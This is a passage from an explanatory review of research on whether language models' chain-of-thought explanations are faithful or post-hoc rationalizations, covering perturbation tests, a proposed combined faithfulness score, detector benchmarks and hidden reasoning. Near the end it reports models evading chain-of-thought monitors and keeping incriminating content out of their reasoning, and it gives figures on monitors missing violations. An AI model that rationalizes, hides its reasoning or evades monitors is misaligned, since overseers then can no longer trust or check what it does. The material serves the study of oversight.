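One version of the method inserts random tokens into the question, adding 20% to its length. It then replaces some of them with tokens that should disturb the explanation more, while a language model checks that the question keeps its meaning. Another version keeps the same words but slightly changes the numbers that represent them inside the model.

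In one example, Mr. Guzman buys 48 doughnuts in 4 boxes, and an inserted word splits the 48 into "4 preferred8". Mistral-7B still answers 12, but explains that 4 boxes of 4 doughnuts make 16 and that 16 / 4 = 12. The table shows how often inserted tokens had this effect, as a share of the questions that each model had originally answered correctly:

| Model | SingleEq (one-step arithmetic) | GSM8K (multi-step arithmetic) | StrategyQA (common sense, yes or no) |
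|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.2% | 14.7% | 16.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.6% | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 5.2% | 9.1% | 18.9% |

Shifting the internal representations gave per-model averages between 5.8% and 15.2%. Jiang and colleagues also tried successful insertions on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o and report "non-trivial" transfer. Insertions for common-sense questions transferred much less to GPT-4o than to GPT-3.5-turbo, while those for GSM8K were more consistent.

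Several details make the success rates less striking. On GSM8K, the full method broke Llama 3 8B's explanation while leaving its answer correct on 14.7% of the questions, compared with 10.0% for random insertions with no search. With the full method, the answer and explanation both stayed correct on 39.0% of the questions, and the answer became wrong on the other 46.3%. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the explanations, and its judgments matched people's on only 74% to 88% of a sample, so its mistakes could account for a good part of the successes. The DeepSeek model had a high success rate on StrategyQA, but its accuracy there was 56% before any change, which is close to guessing.

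The larger limit is that the model answers first, so its explanation is post-hoc by design. Jiang and colleagues chose this order because a broken step often changes the answer too when the reasoning comes first, which is a reason to expect ordinary chains to behave differently. Answering first also limited the test to problems the models could solve or guess without written steps, only 10% to 25% of GSM8K. The results show that explanations of a fixed answer are easy to disrupt, but not how often ordinary reasoning explains an answer that was already fixed.

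Even here, a flawed explanation isn't always a rationalization. In another example, the DeepSeek model correctly answers that three children have 16 balloons. It then treats an inserted word as the name of a fourth child, gets 18, and writes that this doesn't match the answer. The method counts this as a success, although the explanation contradicts the answer rather than justifying it.

### Questions without a useful counterpart

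Reversing a question works for comparisons, but many questions have no natural reverse. A tester can change the numbers in a calculation, but the result is a different problem. A model that recalled \$15 for a familiar puzzle may properly work out \$18 for an unfamiliar one, so a correct answer to the new problem doesn't show that the model worked out the old one. Questions of judgment are even harder to test because, as Arcuschin and colleagues note, they may have several valid arguments, so a change of argument is weaker evidence of rationalization.

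A model with a consistent misconception also passes this test. If it has learned that heavy objects fall faster than light ones in a vacuum, its answers will be consistent: yes when asked whether heavy objects fall faster, and no when asked whether light ones do.

A model can also pass the test because it knows the answer. If it knows that Buffalo is larger than Lota, it can fix its answers to both questions before writing any reasoning, then justify each one correctly. Paired questions therefore work best when the model doesn't know the answer, and they reveal little about how it rationalizes things it knows well. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest penalizing contradictory answers in training, which may reduce the bias. It would also weaken the test, since a model could learn to keep its answers consistent without relying any more on its reasoning.

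## Combining the tests and checking the detector

Different tests can disagree about the same chain. For example, a flawless proof that √2 is irrational passes any check of its steps, even if editing the proof never changes the model's answer. Accepting or rejecting the chain then requires a rule for combining the tests. Shukla and colleagues propose one, but it has no published results yet.

### One score from four signals

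They combine four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| P, step validity | How likely each step is to follow from the question and the steps before it |
| S, support | Whether the answer follows from the chain and responds to edits |
| C, consensus | How strongly the sampled answers agree |
| D, conditional consistency | How alike the reasoning is among samples with the same answer |

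The score is a weighted geometric mean, with weights that add up to 1:

score = 100 × exp(w₁ log P + w₂ log S + w₃ log C + w₄ log D)

An ordinary average can hide a failed signal. With equal weights, three signals at 0.9 and one at 0 average (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 4 = 0.675, which looks respectable even if the failed signal is step validity. The table shows what happens to each kind of average as the fourth signal falls:

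| Fourth signal | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum also exposes the failure, but a single badly calibrated signal could then decide the result. (The full formula adds a small constant to each signal to avoid taking the logarithm of 0. With a constant of 0.001, the geometric mean in the last row would be 0.16.)

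Long chains create the same problem within P. Suppose a verifier rates nineteen steps at 0.99 and one at 0.05. The geometric mean is still 0.85. Shukla and colleagues therefore mix the mean with the lowest rating, and an equal mix gives 0.45. The method also reports the earliest step rated below a set threshold, so a reviewer knows where to start.

The protection the geometric mean gives depends on the weights, which they plan to fit to expert labels. If a signal drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the score falls by 42% at a weight of 0.25 but by only 10% at a weight of 0.05.

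### Sound chains with low scores

A geometric mean suits signals that every good chain should have, such as valid steps, but a good chain need not agree with other samples. If sixteen answers split 8–8 and the formula for C counts only the observed answers, C is 0 and even a perfect derivation scores 0. Variety among valid chains also lowers the score. If sixteen sound chains differ so much that D is 0.1, and the other signals are 0.9, the score is 52, the same as for a chain with a step validity of 0.1 and everything else at 0.9.

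A rationalization can score much higher. In the proof about √2, P is 0.95, C and D are both 1, and support (S) is 0.48 when the answer ignores every edit. With equal weights, the score is 82, compared with 98 if the answer had followed every edit. S is an ordinary average of entailment and sensitivity to edits, so high entailment can offset low sensitivity, which the geometric mean was meant to prevent. Making sensitivity a fifth signal would bring the score close to 0, but it would also lower the scores of models that sensibly correct the tester's error.

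Shukla and colleagues plan to accept chains that score above an upper threshold if uncertainty is low, send those below a lower threshold for review or regeneration, and abstain on the rest. They also flag a suspected silent failure when consensus is high but P or S is low. This silent-failure rule doesn't use D, although one of their hypotheses is that D catches rationalizations behind a shared answer. Leaving D out protects valid variety. It might be better still to remove D from the score as well and treat a low D as a reason to read more of the chains.

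### Abstention and cost

The method gives no score unless at least two edits pass the admission rules. Shukla and colleagues assume that each edit has a 55% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that fewer than two of n edits pass is then

0.45ⁿ + n × 0.55 × 0.45ⁿ⁻¹

The expected abstention rate is 42.5% with three attempted edits and 13.1% with five. Both are planning estimates, since nobody has yet measured how many edits pass. Abstaining on about 40% of chains seems tolerable when experts audit a few important solutions, but not for routine scoring.

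Assuming that edits pass or fail independently is optimistic, because a short chain that states its answer early may have no admissible edits, while a long one may have many. In the extreme case where a chain's edits either all pass or all fail, the method would abstain 45% of the time however many edits it tried.

The combined tests take about 31 model calls and use an estimated 12 to 25 times the tokens of a single answer. Many calls can run at once, so the wait would be four to seven rounds. The lower estimate looks too low, because sixteen extra chains alone use about sixteen times the output of one. A smaller version uses four samples and at least seven calls, but it skips the edits, which are the most direct test of whether the answer depends on the text.

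### Labels, judges and rare cases

To check a detector, researchers need labels that don't depend on it. In the planned study, two annotators judge each chain with its answer hidden, then see the answer and judge whether it follows from the chain. A third annotator settles disagreements. The answer is hidden at first because an annotator who knows that \$15 is correct might excuse the invented adjustment. Hiding it can't fully prevent this with grade-school problems, because an annotator can work out \$15 in seconds.

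Annotators shouldn't see the detector's output either. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author reviewed 90 records of AI agents at work with the automatic labels visible, and for 67 of them confirmed all the labels in a single step. The paper acknowledges that this favors agreement. Rare cases can also make agreement look better than it is. For the label recording whether the agent had genuinely verified its work, 75 of 81 human labels were negative, so a detector that always answered "no" would have matched 93% of them. The paper instead reports a Cohen's κ of only 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

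The labelling method also affects the measured rate, as Young's two rates for acknowledged hints showed. For the same cases, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports a rate of 74.4% with keyword matching alone, which is between Young's two rates. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the rates from Young's two methods differ by 30.6 percentage points.

Shukla and colleagues require verifier models to come from a different family than the model under test. For example, a DeepSeek model judges Llama, Llama judges Mistral, and Mistral judges DeepSeek. Using a different size or prompt within the same family doesn't count. However, the DeepSeek model could be a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and some of those are built on Llama, so the study would have to avoid using a Llama-based version to judge Llama.

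The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The monitor missed 19% of violations when it read only the record of actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. The institute warned that related models may share blind spots. But both figures come from the same monitor, so they don't show that its relationship to GPT-6 Astra caused the misses. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or an explanation.

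The study also needs enough silent failures to measure. Shukla and colleagues expect them in 10% of chains, so they doubled the number of labelled chains from 1,200 to 2,400 to get about 240 silent failures. Even a decent detector would raise many false alarms at that rate. One that caught 80% of the silent failures and wrongly flagged 10% of the other chains would produce 192 correct flags and 216 false ones.

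A narrower test, using only questions where all sixteen answers agree, can show whether D adds anything to answer entropy. Entropy is 0 on every such question, so it can't rank them and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. If D does reliably better, it contains information that entropy lacks. But 0.5 is a low bar, so D should also beat simpler signals, such as the length of the chain or a rating from a model that reads it once.

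### Benchmarks with case-by-case labels

*FaithCoT-Bench* individually labels over 1,000 chains from four models on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or selective explanations. They settled disagreements by discussion and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. The final agreement (κ between 0.81 and 0.97) therefore doesn't show how well they would have agreed independently.

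The benchmark compares eleven methods, and the table gives F1 scores for eight of them, averaged here over the four subjects. A dash means the method needs access the researchers didn't have.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 23 |
| Removing steps | 40 | 40 |
| Early answering | 51 | 46 |
| Adding mistakes | 57 | 40 |
| Tracing the answer's probability | 51 | – |
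| Information gain from the chain | 30 | – |
| Model judging each step | 67 | 39 |
| Model judging the whole chain | 74 | 47 |

A judge that reads the whole chain does best on Llama's reasoning, but on Gemini's it barely beats early answering. Its F1 is probably lower on Gemini partly because there are fewer bad cases to find, which tends to reduce F1. Random guessing scores lower on Gemini too. None of the eleven methods compares sampled chains with each other, so the benchmark provides no evidence about conditional consistency.

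Some of the same researchers later built a detector that uses the model's internals. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces which internal features contribute to selected words in each sentence, turns this into a graph, and measures how much it differs from a graph of the written reasoning. On Llama's chains, the detector's F1 scores ranged from 60.8 to 79.7. The researchers describe this as the best performance so far, but their comparison leaves out the judge that reads the whole chain. That judge had scored higher on the logic questions (77.7 against 60.8) and slightly higher on average over the four subjects (73.6 against 71.2).

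Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalyzed the benchmark and found that 69% of the unfaithful chains ended in wrong answers. A detector could therefore look good just by spotting wrong answers, and perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong would give an AUROC of about 0.70. They separated right from wrong answers to remove this effect:

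| Signal | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Effect of removing steps | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The column for right answers applies to the sixteen answers of \$15, and the judge does fairly well there. But the judge and the annotators read the same text, so 0.83 mostly measures how well the judge reproduces the annotators' reading. The annotators also probably knew which answers were correct. In addition, the column is based on few unfaithful cases. Angdembay and colleagues count 107 among 789 correct answers in the released data, whereas *FaithCoT-Bench* reports 185 among 790.

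The last row is below 0.5, so removing steps changed the answer more for chains that people had labelled unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can solve it again with a step missing, while a rationalization depends closely on its text. Alternatively, the labels may be wrong. If removing a step changes the answer, the text probably helped produce it, so the chain isn't a rationalization in the causal sense, even if people labelled it unfaithful.

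Artificial rationalizations are easier to collect, but they may not resemble natural ones. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to justify a given correct answer, and probes could distinguish these chains from ordinary solutions in every model. Probes trained this way in Llama and Qwen didn't transfer to the chains people had labelled, and probes trained on answers that changed after a hint transferred only in some settings. The hint-based labels are also imperfect, since the models solved 59% of the hinted problems on one further attempt without the hint.

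*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers build tasks whose output reveals which intermediate calculations the model must have done. It cautions that labels from such tasks, like expert labels, may not apply to other tasks and models.

### When the reasoning is hidden

Many users of commercial models never see the full reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary written by a different model, but newer Claude models omit it by default. Some Claude models may refuse if asked to reveal their internal reasoning in the visible answer. Anthropic returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, and for some accounts it returns an error if the user changes earlier messages and then sends that reasoning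 back.

These restrictions affect the tests differently:

| Test | With hidden or summarized reasoning |
|---|---|
| Answer agreement and entropy | Still possible |
| Changing the question | Still possible |
| Early answering | Only on models that let users turn reasoning off |
| Conditional consistency | Compares summaries, not the reasoning itself |
| Truncation, edits and resampling | Not possible on the original reasoning |
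| Probes and steering | Not possible without the model's activations |

Users can't turn off reasoning on some models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Summaries are also a poor basis for measuring conditional consistency. The summarizing model might leave out the \$5 adjustment as a minor detail, or describe sixteen different chains in similar terms, which would raise D.

Users can still ask for a worked solution and check it as they would one in a textbook. A valid solution supports the answer, whatever the hidden reasoning contained.

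OpenAI's statements about relying on reasoning text became less reassuring during 2026. In March, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' difficulty controlling their reasoning text as good news for monitoring. In September, the *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model could control its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitors, mostly in tests that instructed it to. OpenAI concluded that auditors also need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

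In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better base models can do more reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain. They consider these imperfect indicators, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. The first finding matters for rationalization because a model that can solve a problem without written steps can settle on its answer before writing any. In documentation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. All of these statements concern monitoring for misbehavior, and none gives a rate of rationalization in ordinary problem solving.

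### Solving a flagged problem again

When a detector flags a chain, the obvious response is to repair the bad step, which Shukla and colleagues plan to do when step validity is low. Their system keeps the steps before the first suspect one, writes several new endings, and chooses the highest-scoring one if it improves enough on the original.

They advise against repairing the original reasoning when consensus is high and support is low, because the answer may constrain every repair. A model that has to fix "55 − 40 = 10" with \$15 already in its context may write a better rationalization. Instead, they propose getting an independent solution from a different prompt, model or symbolic program that is given neither the original reasoning nor its answer. A model from another family is the safer choice.

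The system then compares the steps before it compares the answers. In the profit example, the new solution has 55 − 40 = 15 where the flagged chain has 10, so the error is plain. If the system compared the answers first, it would find \$15 in both, and a reviewer might stop there.

If the new solution follows the same validated route to the same answer, it replaces the original explanation. If both the route and the answer differ, the case goes to further review. A valid solution that reaches \$15 by a different route, such as counting up from 40, supports the answer but doesn't validate the flagged chain or show how the first model reached \$15.

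Shukla and colleagues plan to have experts judge whether these corrections work, and to count how often a correction damages a sound chain. They also plan to count "false reassurances", in which the score goes up but the reasoning is no more valid. Step repair seems especially prone to these, because it uses the score to choose among new endings.
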